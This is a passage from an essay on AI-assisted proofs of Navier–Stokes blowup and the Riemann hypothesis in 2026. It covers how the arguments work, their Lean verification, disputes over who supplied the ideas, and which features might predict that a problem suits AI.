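The pulses cancel the worst part of the leftover force, but what remains is still not smooth. The proof corrects the flow, recalculates the leftover force, and then corrects the flow again. Each cycle makes the leftover force vanish slightly faster as the flow approaches the singularity. If h is 0.005, gaining one factor of τ takes 2,000 cycles. The proof shows that each cycle can follow the one before and then adds up infinitely many corrections, so nobody has to carry out the cycles individually.

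The last steps cut the flow off at a finite distance and show that no other solution with the same force and bounded energy could stay smooth. The argument does not depend on finding a numerical solution. If the agents searched, they searched through possible arguments to find a way to fit these pieces together, as in the unit distance problem.

### Checking the proof and understanding it

The Lean check shows that the theorem is correct. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof is not a faithful translation of the paper. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another, and the Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the two use different arguments to reach different bounds. The researchers say that people still have to check the written proof separately, though they do not claim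 it is wrong.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, of Fudan University, wrote a more readable version of the proof, covering the vortex in Part I and the pulses in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). They claimed no original mathematical contribution. In November they released *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which keeps two of OpenAI's ideas and is still more than 100 pages long.

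Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem "as a source of further advances". Mathematicians had already learned something about the proof's limits, but Brumfiel (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that they were not learning much from it.

Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) that a flow of OpenAI's type cannot break down if the force is zero or *analytic*, meaning that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. In the core, OpenAI's flow is exactly symmetrical around the axis. If the force is zero or analytic, the velocity is analytic too, so symmetry in the core implies symmetry everywhere. This rules out the pulses, which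 break the symmetry. Constantin and colleagues then proved that a symmetrical flow with the same growth rates stays smooth.

So OpenAI's method depends on the carefully shaped force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quotes Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, as saying that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not". Córdoba disagreed that a force was unnatural, since every fluid we know of is subject to one. The agents had answered the official question but avoided the version most specialists were working on.

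### A breakdown without any force

On 20 November, the day Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he and Buckmaster proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no external force. With heavy use of AI and a Lean formalization, they found an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact solution exists near it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this strategy as "one of the expected paths".

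The solution is *discretely* self-similar, meaning its shape repeats only at certain moments. If the scaling factor is 2, the flow a quarter of a second before the breakdown has the same shape as it had one second before the breakdown, but is half as large and twice as fast. Between those moments its shape can change. The shape repeats again a sixteenth of a second before the breakdown, and so on, infinitely many times in the last second. The theorems against exactly self-similar flows do not rule this out.

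This result fits the search view better than OpenAI's does. A numerical approximation with a strict error bound is a finite object, even though the singular flow it approximates is not. Here such an approximation was enough to settle the question, so it served as a finite witness. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the next day that the key numerical calculation was not yet public. Without it, outsiders could not tell how hard the approximation had been to find or how much of the search AI had guided.

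### Who supplied the ideas

Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Quanta Magazine reported that both AI-assisted teams had relied heavily on their work. Alpöge and Buckmaster clearly relied on it, since their September results extended the same method, but it is less clear that OpenAI did.

In the Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa method, as Tao (2026) explains, the large-scale flow amplifies small corrections until they become dominant, but the corrections barely affect the large-scale flow. OpenAI's vortex also amplifies its pulses, but they serve mainly to push back on the vortex. This is closer to earlier work by Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi on using oscillations to produce a chosen stress in a fluid. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper cites that work, but none of its 16 references is to Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, though OpenAI's paper on the Euler equations cites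 them. The pair's clearest contribution to OpenAI's proof was showing that a designed force was a promising way to attack the problem, but the agents might have got even that idea from Fefferman's list of statements, which the researchers gave them.

There is also a dispute over whether OpenAI benefited from Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished work. The pair had used OpenAI's models, among others, and Quanta Magazine understood Buckmaster to be suggesting that the company or its agents might have had access to that work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it before it was public, but acknowledges that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The differences between the proofs make direct copying unlikely, but they are not evidence of what a model did or didn't learn in training. The rumour itself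 was also useful, because it suggested that Millennium problems were within reach, which is the kind of short hint that Gowers described.

Most of the ideas in OpenAI's proof were already in print. Leray had suggested self-similar collapse. Paul Billant and François Gallaire had published a criterion for when a rotating flow amplifies disturbances, and other physicists had worked out how waves behave in a shearing, viscous fluid. The new part was a single flow where all these effects balance closely enough to leave a smooth force. This required no new theory, but it combined fluid physics with a technique from pure mathematics. Such a link can count as conceptual insight, though I would call this a modest case because researchers in both areas already studied the same equations.

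The proof without a force needed even fewer new ideas, since specialists already knew the general plan. They lacked a good enough approximate solution and the long estimates needed to turn it into a rigorous proof. This kind of search could succeed only because solutions can break down without a force. If they had always stayed smooth, there would have been no singular flow to approximate, and Tao's averaged equation shows that the usual energy arguments could not have proved smoothness.

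## How the Riemann hypothesis was proved

A numerical approximation of this kind could not have settled the Riemann hypothesis. All the zeros are where Riemann thought they were, so the proof had to cover infinitely many of them at once. Before the full proof in November, AI produced two partial results, in August and October. All three results combined trial and error with ideas, but in very different proportions.

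### The zeros and the primes

Number theorists usually count primes with weights, because this makes the formulas simpler. In the *von Mangoldt sum* up to X, every prime p adds log p, and so does every higher power of p. For X = 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 each add log 2, the numbers 3 and 9 each add log 3, 5 adds log 5 and 7 adds log 7, for a total of about 7.83. For X = 100, the sum is about 94.05. As X grows, the ratio of the sum to X approaches 1.

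Riemann discovered that the difference between such a count and its smooth estimate is a combination of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function. If a zero has real part β and imaginary part γ, the height of its wave is about X^β / |γ|. The lowest zero above the real axis has real part 1/2 and imaginary part about 14.13, so at X = 10¹² its wave is about 71,000 high. If that zero's real part were 7/8, the wave would be more than two billion high.

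The nonreal zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1. They are symmetrical about the *critical line*, where the real part is 1/2, so any zero to the right of the line has a partner at the same height to the left. The Riemann hypothesis is that no such pairs exist. It implies that the von Mangoldt sum never differs from X by much more than √X.

Mathematicians ask the same question about many related functions, including the Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the one for zeta but with a repeating pattern of coefficients. One example is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes divide between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions in the strip also lie on the critical line. *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook,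 2026) describes a sequence of increasingly general conjectures of this kind. Alpöge and Claude proved the first two together, and attention has moved to the third, the extended hypothesis, which concerns larger number systems.

### Sixty agents in August

The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof as of early 2025, but mathematicians had proved that a growing share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. G. H. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many do, and Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that they make up a positive share of the total. Norman Levinson raised the proven share to more than one third in 1974 with a new method, which others refined to reach more than five twelfths in 2020.

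In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from its own logs, adds that 106 of the ideas passed Claude's first tests. When Claude reviewed those 106 in a new session, it found only restatements of known theorems, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, finite numerical checks and near-tautologies.

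Sumner told it to try again. This time Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 agents. Each agent had a written brief and could see the others' work only in files it was told to read. Sumner mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going", and occasionally asked for more directions.

The agents had to test their ideas against control objects. One was the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which has the same kind of symmetry as zeta but has zeros off the line. Unlike zeta, it is not a product with one factor for each prime. An argument that uses only the symmetry would prove the hypothesis for both functions, so it must be wrong. Another control was an imaginary system of "primes" constructed to have a zero off the line. These tests quickly ruled out most approaches.

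Claude later sorted the 60 launches by outcome. Thirty attempts on the hypothesis produced nothing useful, including two that never ran. Thirteen launches checked other agents' work, and two supplied the central ideas of the theorem that Claude eventually proved.

#### A count that turned out to be zero

André Weil had shown that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain expression, computable from the primes, is never negative. One agent tried to construct a mathematical space in which this would hold automatically. It reported that the natural candidate contained many negative directions, and Claude set the result aside.

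Twelve hours later, after Sumner asked for more ideas, Claude returned to this failure. A theorem from the 1940s and later work on it relate negative directions to zeros off the line. If an agent could use the primes to show that there were few negative directions, that would prove that there were few zeros off the line. Claude gave this task to an agent labelled E2.

According to E2's log, which Anthropic also published, the agent concluded after about 50 minutes that the number of negative directions was zero in every case it could compute. A limit of these counts can't rule out misplaced zeros, because the finite calculation doesn't detect them through negative directions. Ninety minutes later, E2 had written out an argument that counted the positive directions instead and implied that at least half the zeros lie on the critical line.

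#### From one half to two thirds

*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) explains the argument. For a long stretch of the strip containing N zeros, Claude builds a square table of numbers, with about N rows, from Weil's expression. The table has one *eigenvalue* per row, a number that measures how much the table stretches or flips space in a particular direction. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the table's diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all its entries. Weil's formula gives both sums from the primes alone, so Claude doesn't need to know where the zeros are. In suitable units, the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3.

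The zeros limit how many eigenvalues can be positive. Each zero on the critical line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each pair of zeros off the line.

Suppose N is 1,000. The positive eigenvalues add up to at least 1,000, and their squares to at most 1,333. If there are k positive eigenvalues, their squares add up to at least 1,000,000/k, so k is at least 750. If p pairs of zeros lie off the line, at most 1,000 − 2p zeros lie on it, and there are at most 1,000 − p positive eigenvalues. So p is at most 250, and at least 500 of the 1,000 zeros are on the line.

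Claude had another agent look for a better way to use the pairs. An isolated zero on the line adds 1 to the sum of the eigenvalues and 1 to the sum of their squares. An isolated pair off the line adds 2 to the first sum, but one of its two eigenvalues is negative, so the other must be greater than 2 and its square greater than 4. If 1,000 zeros include p pairs off the line, the squares add up to at least (1,000 − 2p) + 4p. This sum cannot exceed 1,333, so p is at most about 167, and at least about 667 zeros are on the line.

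Real zeros are not isolated, and their effects on the table overlap. The agent dealt with this by proving a general inequality. Let P be the part of the table that comes from zeros on the line and Q the part that comes from the pairs. Then

r ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖²

where r is the number of nonzero eigenvalues of P, b is the number of positive eigenvalues of Q, tr means the sum of the eigenvalues, and ‖P + Q‖² is the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues of the whole table. Since tr P + tr Q is about N, the first two terms equal 4N − 2 tr P. Each pair uses two zeros, so tr P + 2b is at most about N, and subtracting 2 tr P and 4b costs at most 2N. The last term is 4N/3. So r, and with it the number of zeros on the line, is at least 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3. A better choice of test functions raises the share to 67.2%.

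Hugh Montgomery had used the same two sums in 1973 to show that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that they don't coincide with others, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. His calculation relied on the inequality m² ≥ 2m − 1, which holds because (m − 1)² cannot be negative. Claude mentioned this inequality in its brief for the second agent, and the agent found a version for tables of numbers that needs no assumption about where the zeros are.

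#### Reviewers who could not see one another

When E2 reported its result, Claude responded, "my prior is that it's wrong", because the record had taken decades to reach 41.6%. Claude then told three agents to find the error, without letting them see each other's reports. One looked for zeros outside the chosen stretch that might affect the count. Another checked whether the calculation with primes implicitly assumed the Riemann hypothesis. The third checked the algebra and ran the whole procedure on control functions. Certifying more zeros on the line than these functions have would have invalidated the argument, but the procedure certified fewer.

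A fourth agent replaced the remaining approximations with exact error terms. Another reproved the calculation with primes from its statement alone, and two more checked the inequality behind the two-thirds result. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist read the paper, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman did. The result now has a Lean proof.

The August work is close to what supporters of tireless search describe, since each attempt took little effort, bad ones were rejected quickly, and nobody had aimed at the result. But the useful steps were changes of viewpoint. Claude used an obstruction as a tool, and E2 reversed a useless count. The ingredients were already in print, and Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya had asked what would follow if somebody could remove the assumption of the Riemann hypothesis from Montgomery's proof. Anthropic describes the result as combining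 this line of work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

Scientific American stressed that Claude had answered a similar-sounding question, not the Riemann hypothesis itself. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and the paper gives good reasons. The method would not detect zeros off the critical line if they made up a vanishing share of the total. Some functions with zeros off the line also satisfy its assumptions. No argument that uses only this information about the primes can show that more than about 68.2% of the zeros are simple. *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) reached a higher proportion in October with related tools, but for the weaker property of being either simple or on the line.

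### October and the strip beyond seven eighths

Even if 99.9% of the zeros were on the line, a single pair far from it could still dominate the error in the count of primes. OpenAI's October release contained a theorem that neither the zeta function nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part greater than 7/8. Mathematicians call such a bound, with any fixed number below 1 in place of 7/8, a quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

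Earlier theorems had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows higher up the strip, so zeros could have come arbitrarily close to real part 1. The new theorem limits the error in the von Mangoldt sum to at most about X^(7/8), ignoring logarithms, which is roughly one part in three trillion at X = 10¹⁰⁰. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that "the vast majority" of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow.

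The proof estimates an average of coefficients of a *cubic theta function* in two ways. An ordinary theta function is a sum of waves whose frequencies are the square numbers, and a symmetry relates its values at small and large inputs. The cubic version has a similar symmetry and belongs to the number system you get by adding a cube root of 1 to the whole numbers. The average depends on a length Z, which can be as large as we like. In *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, Liu (2026) explains how the two estimates fit together.

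The symmetry of the theta function shows that the average is at most about Z^(3/16). The other estimate comes from rewriting the average as a different sum, whose main part contains 1 divided by an L-function. This fraction becomes infinite where the L-function is zero, and a zero with real part β makes the main part grow like Z^(β − 11/16). If β were greater than 7/8, the exponent would be greater than 3/16, and the average would exceed the bound from the theta function.

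Most of the proof deals with the other parts of the sum, which might have cancelled this growth. They involve many related L-functions, any of which could have misplaced zeros. Such a zero forces two other sums to be large at the same time, and the proof limits how often this can happen. This limit holds only if there are no zeros beyond 11/12, so OpenAI's model first proved that bound with a simpler version of the average. It then included carefully chosen prime factors in the average and improved the bound to 7/8.

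Liu, with help from AI models, adjusted the method's three main parameters and lowered 7/8, or 0.875, to about 0.874957. Liu also proved that these estimates cannot give a lower value. Getting to 1/2 required another argument.

Extending the theorem to other functions was easier. Within a week of the release, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) showed that the zeta function of every number field has no zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. An AI system, AxiomProver, generated the proof and checked it in Lean.

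Specialists could read the 7/8 proof, unlike many of the other October results. Quanta Magazine reports that it introduced no new concepts, contrary to what mathematicians had long expected, and that it relied partly on techniques of Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This makes it a conceptual insight in the sense that it links known ideas in a new way, as the unit distance construction did. But a finished proof doesn't include the averages that the model tried and dropped, so we can't tell from it how much searching the model did to find the link.

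### Stepanov's polynomial

Alpöge's proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's elementary proof of Weil's theorem for curves. For an equation such as y² = f(x) over a finite number system with q elements, the theorem limits how far the number of solutions can differ from q. Each x for which f(x) is a nonzero square gives two solutions, one for each square root. Proving the theorem therefore means showing that f(x) is a nonzero square for about half of the q values of x, with an error of about √q.

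Stepanov looked for a polynomial that has a zero of high *multiplicity* at each of these values. A polynomial has a zero of multiplicity m at a if (x − a)ᵐ divides it. The degree of a nonzero polynomial is at least the number of its zeros, counted with multiplicity. For example, if a polynomial of degree 60 has zeros of multiplicity 5 at every point of some set, the set has at most 12 points.

To find the polynomial, Stepanov wrote it with unknown coefficients. It has a zero of multiplicity m wherever the polynomial and its first m − 1 derivatives all vanish, and these conditions are linear equations in the coefficients. In a number system with q elements, the derivative of x^q is qx^(q − 1), which is zero because q counts as zero there. Powers of x^q therefore behave like constants when differentiated, which reduces the number of equations. With more unknowns than equations, a nonzero polynomial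 satisfying them must exist.

The resulting degree is about mq/2 + cq, where c depends on f but not on q. Dividing by m shows that the set has at most about q/2 + cq/m points. If q is around a million and m is 1, the error term is about a million times c, which makes the bound useless. If m is 1,000, the error falls to about 1,000c, the size Weil's theorem requires, so the argument needs a multiplicity m of about √q. A similar polynomial for the values at which f(x) is not a square gives the bound in the other direction.

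Whole numbers resemble polynomials in many ways. A prime that divides a whole number is like a zero of a polynomial, and the number's size is like the polynomial's degree. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7 must be at least 210, just as a polynomial with many zeros must have a large degree. But Stepanov obtained high multiplicity by taking derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in a way that serves the same purpose.

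### A redundant theorem and a toy setting

OpenAI's October release also contained a theorem ruling out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical real zeros, extremely close to 1, of certain L-functions. Such zeros had troubled number theorists for decades. The 7/8 theorem in the same release also rules them out, so the Siegel zero theorem was redundant.

Alpöge was interested in its method. Each L-function of this type assigns +1 or −1 to almost every prime, and a Siegel zero would make the primes with −1 unusually numerous. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) explains how the proof uses this. The proof constructs a determinant, a single number calculated from a square table, that is not zero and is divisible by many of these primes, so it must be very large. A standard inequality limits its size, and if there were too many such primes, the determinant would have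 to exceed that limit. David Cantor and Ernst Straus had made this kind of comparison for a different problem in 1982.

Alpöge recognized the argument as Stepanov's without multiplicity. By his account, he then combined two quite different ideas from a toy setting, one of which gave a very simple proof of a famous relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The toy setting appears to be arithmetic with remainders modulo q. Weil and Deligne had already proved the corresponding theorems there, but Alpöge and Claude wanted a new proof that would be easier to imitate.

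His sketch of that proof runs roughly as follows. Give each remainder x a weight t(x) of size at most 1, and suppose you want to show that the sum M of all the weights is no bigger than about √q. Choose k remainders x₁, …, xₖ and multiply their weights. Let N be the sum of these products over all choices for which q divides x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₖ₋₁xₖ. Roughly one choice in q should satisfy this condition, so we can write

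qN = Mᵏ + R

where R is an error. Fourier analysis shows that R is at most (√q)ᵏ times a fixed power of q. In the cases Alpöge considers, cohomology shows that the main parts of qN and Mᵏ have opposite signs. They therefore can't cancel each other, and neither can be larger than R. Taking the k-th root, M is at most √q times a factor that approaches 1 as k grows. Deligne had removed an unwanted factor in the same way, by taking high powers.

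### The chain of theta lifts

To prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, Alpöge and Claude needed a counterpart to multiplicity that exists over the whole numbers. They used *theta lifts*. A theta lift starts with an automorphic form, a function with a very large group of symmetries. Multiplying it by a suitable theta function and averaging the result produces a new automorphic form with a different group of symmetries. Repeating the procedure on each new form produces a chain.

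According to Alpöge, one suitable determinant gave the equivalent of multiplicity two, and further lifts gave more. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion that the chain should have length √X for the von Mangoldt sum up to X.

Stepanov's arithmetic helps explain the number of lifts. A multiplicity of m reduced the error from about q to about q/m, so m had to be about √q. If each lift stands in for one unit of multiplicity, a chain of √X lifts should reduce an error of size X to about √X, as the Riemann hypothesis requires. For X = 10¹², the chain would have about a million lifts. "And yet, what else could it be?" Alpöge adds. Anyone who takes the analogy seriously could easily guess the number, but few people would expect a chain that grows with X to remain under control.

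One of the August agents had also looked at towers of theta lifts as a way to obtain positivity away from the critical line, but reported finding no way to do it. Claude had therefore already considered the tool three months earlier, as part of a different plan.

Other mathematicians had tried to imitate the proofs for curves. In *An essay on the Riemann Hypothesis*, Connes describes a framework based on noncommutative geometry that carries over many ingredients of Weil's proof. Litt had also expected a proof like Weil's. Alpöge and Claude instead started from Stepanov's proof, which uses far less theory, though they needed a great deal of theory to replace the derivatives it uses.

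### Who contributed what

Alpöge had planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. By his account, he chose the direction, saw the connection between OpenAI's determinant and Stepanov's method, and guided Claude to a situation like the toy setting. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Alpöge says he has little mastery of automorphic forms with large symmetry groups, where the last part of the argument takes place.

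Alpöge's announcement includes a timeline, compiled by Claude, that runs from OpenAI's determinant on 6 October to the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. The outline above is less certain than the theorem because, for the parts in which Claude was the expert, Alpöge is paraphrasing a machine-written summary that he warns might make no sense.

If his account is right, the most valuable human contribution was Alpöge's recognition that the method behind the theorem about Siegel zeros might matter more than its conclusion. No score would have favoured that theorem, since a stronger one appeared alongside it. Jordan Ellenberg had done something similar with AlphaEvolve's short program. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain also looks like an idea, but without a record of Claude's attempts, nobody outside Anthropic can say how many other suggestions came before it.

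### Reading 17 million lines

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge released the proof as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper. Alpöge had generated a written version with Claude, but it was more than 250,000 pages long. Its first theorem was that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

The Lean community and the number theorist Michael Rubinstein began checking the proof at once. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files on computers at the University of Waterloo, searched them for hidden assumptions and ran them through Lean's kernel and an independent kernel. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports no errors. According to the Lean community blog, the final checks used an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not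 have affected.

Understanding the proof is going more slowly. Tao ranked the results of 20 November by how well people had digested them and put this proof last. Rubinstein has used Claude and other models to write a guide to the zeta function case in the style of classical number theory. The 265-page draft of 22 November deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that inequality to 13 statements. It proves none of the 13 outright, so for now a reader has to trust Lean for them.

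On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic published a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. By the next day the compact edition had passed Rubinstein's checks with six kernels.

### What an unreadable proof is evidence of

The number theorist Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He argues that in the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but that proving and understanding are now separate achievements.

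Calegari borrows an image from Litt to compare the discovery of the proof to finding a book in the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. In this comparison, Alpöge found the book with the proof and took it off the shelf, and now everyone can try to read it. That would make the discovery a search, with the insight still to come. When a reader objected that the image leaves out Alpöge's own part, Calegari agreed and added that he doesn't know how to judge the achievement.

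The length of the code is poor evidence that the proof has no ideas. Anthropic's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is about as long, and number theorists have understood the theorem's proof since the 1990s. People don't always understand human-written proofs either. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it before an AI company formalized it this autumn.

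We can learn more from how much a proof can be shortened. The proof about Pythagorean triples was huge because it had to rule out so many separate cases. The Riemann proof, however, became more than 200 times shorter in five days. Much of the reduction may have come from removing repetition and unnecessary generality in the code, and a shorter formal proof is not necessarily clearer; the solution to the Robbins problem is short but explains very little. Still, a proof made up mainly of separate cases would have been much harder to shorten.

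The proof also has a plan that people can describe. It builds on Stepanov's method and centres on an inequality, and there is a reason for the length of the chain. A search that had merely stumbled on a valid sequence of steps would be unlikely to produce such a plan. For these reasons, it is more plausible that the proof contains ideas nobody has fully extracted than that it contains none. Its use of theta lifts in place of multiplicity is closer to a new connection between areas, which Tao had allowed for, than to a new type of mathematics.

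Number theorists could still show this view to be wrong. If they prove Rubinstein's 13 statements by hand and explain why a lift behaves like a unit of multiplicity, the proof will look like conceptual insight that a machine expressed badly. If each statement turns out to depend on thousands of unrelated estimates, the case for search will be stronger. Another test is whether the method works on other problems. Alpöge expects it to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, but as of early December he had not announced a proof.

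### Masullo's manuscript

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil wrote on his blog that Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, was also working on a proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo's 940-page manuscript takes a different approach. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says it has a number of problems and is far from ready.

Calegari thought it was a mistake to publicize the manuscript, because Vakil is president of the American Mathematical Society and the post looked like an endorsement. It also encouraged newspapers to describe a battle between humans and machines. Persiflage reports rumours from around 2017 that Masullo had proved this and several other famous conjectures, which made Calegari doubtful, though the two have never met. Several people have sent Calegari AI-written reports of serious errors in the manuscript. He gives them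 little weight because models often describe easily fixed mistakes as serious. Calegari says Masullo will deserve praise if he completes an independent proof, which mathematicians could then compare with Claude's.

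## Whether the two kinds can be told apart in advance

Few people would have put the Riemann hypothesis near the top of a list of problems for AI to solve in 2026. Mathematicians and AI researchers had suggested various features that might make a problem suitable for a machine. Six of them should be good signs:

- a finite witness, such as a counterexample, probably exists
- a computer can check partial results cheaply
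- the relevant tools are scattered across different fields
- there is a solved analogue
- the problem splits into parts
- people have made steady progress on it

A known barrier should be a bad sign, and so should a statement about objects that nobody has yet constructed. The results of 2026 allow a rough test of all eight signs.

### Finite witnesses and cheap checks

Anyone who finds a witness has settled the problem, however they found it. The clearest example from 2026 is the Jacobian conjecture, which is the claim that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant of the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant. To check a counterexample, you confirm that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which cannot happen if the map has an inverse. Alpöge announced Claude's counterexample on a Sunday afternoon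 in July. Others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

Other cases fit less well. One number could settle Erdős's question about m + τ(m), and one sequence of moves could settle each of the 550 remaining Andrews–Curtis pairs, but searches have found neither. AI has also proved the Unique Games conjecture, Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals and the lower bound for matrix multiplication, none of which a finite witness could have settled. The searches may have failed because the number and the sequences don't exist. But a forecaster wouldn't know that in advance, so this sign is only useful to someone who already has a good idea of the answer.

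Ease of checking used to separate the two kinds of problem more clearly than it does now. Before 2026, a computer could quickly check a colouring or a counterexample, while a long proof took referees months. That difference mostly disappeared once AI could write Lean proofs of almost any length. The Lean community vouched for the 17-million-line Riemann proof within five days of its announcement.

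Problems still differ in whether a computer can detect progress in an unfinished attempt. AlphaEvolve depends on detecting such progress, but the model that found the unit distance construction apparently did not, since the intermediate steps towards it would have brought no improvement.

### Scattered tools and solved analogues

A model has read about far more techniques than any mathematician can master. Suppose a proof needs two particular techniques out of 1,000 in use. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, a mathematician who knows 50 techniques well knows only 1,225, or about one in 400. With three techniques, the figure is about one combination in 8,500. Problems that need such combinations should therefore stay open for a long time and then turn out to be fairly easy for a machine.

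Many of the year's solutions combined tools from separate fields. The unit distance construction brought towers of number systems into plane geometry, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof combined fluid physics with a technique from pure mathematics. Scattered tools are the best explanation on the list, but they are nearly useless for prediction because nobody knows which fields a proof will combine until somebody has the proof. The closest a forecaster could come is to check whether all the serious attempts so far have come from people with the same training.

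A solved analogue is easier to recognise in advance. Any step of its proof that does not carry over becomes a smaller and more definite problem. OpenAI's agents had their own Euler proof to work from when they solved Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge and Claude had Stepanov's proof for curves.

Analogous problems can have opposite answers. The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, one of the problems in Epoch AI's benchmark, is the claim that every smooth four-dimensional space with the basic shape of a sphere is the standard smooth sphere. Perelman proved the three-dimensional version, and John Milnor showed in 1956 that the seven-dimensional version is false. A searcher who knows both answers still can't tell whether to look for a proof or a counterexample in four dimensions. An analogue can also go unused for a long time, as Weil's theorem did for about 80 years.

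### Parts and partial progress

Splitting a problem into parts can greatly reduce the searching needed to solve it. In a proof with ten lemmas, for example, each attempt at a lemma might have a 50% chance of success. A searcher who can check the lemmas one at a time would then need about 20 lemma attempts in total, while one who can check only the finished proof would need about 1,000 complete attempts.

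Finding the right way to split a problem is often most of the work of solving it. OpenAI's model settled Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals only by avoiding the plan that researchers had favoured. Rubinstein split the Riemann hypothesis neatly into 13 statements, but could do so only after the proof existed.

Steady progress was one of the worst signs in 2026, though it seems like the most sensible one. Anyone extrapolating from decades of small improvements to 3-SAT algorithms would have expected 1.3ⁿ to become 1.29ⁿ, not an algorithm that eventually beats every bound of this kind. The exponent for matrix multiplication stops at 2.25, although its fall from 2.81 to about 2.37 over half a century had encouraged the belief that it would eventually reach 2.

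A lack of progress was just as misleading. Erdős raised his prize for the unit distance problem from $300 to $500 in 1995, according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). By then his lower bound had stood for 49 years and the best upper bound for 11, and neither improved again before the conjecture was settled. Such records show how far people have got with their current methods, so they are a poor guide to what a machine could do with a different one.

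### Barriers and missing objects

P versus NP has three well-known barriers and is still open, which is what we would expect if barriers are a sign that a problem will be hard to solve. VP versus VNP fits this pattern less well, because AI solved it even though specialists had worried that a version of the natural proofs barrier might apply there too.

Some barriers block only one of a problem's possible answers. Tao's averaged Navier–Stokes equation was discouraging for anyone trying to prove smoothness but mildly encouraging for anyone looking for a breakdown, and the solution turned out to be a breakdown. A forecaster should therefore ask which answer a barrier blocks before counting it against a problem.

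The sign about missing objects applies most directly to Yang–Mills, where somebody has to construct the theory before anyone can prove that it has a mass gap. That problem is also open, but one case is very little evidence, and AI has built some objects that people lacked, including the non-sofic group and the new code in the Unique Games proof. Litt applied a stronger version of the sign to the Riemann hypothesis, predicting that its *proof* would need objects nobody had defined. Whether a proof will need new objects is much harder to judge in advance than whether the statement makes sense, and Litt's prediction so far looks wrong.

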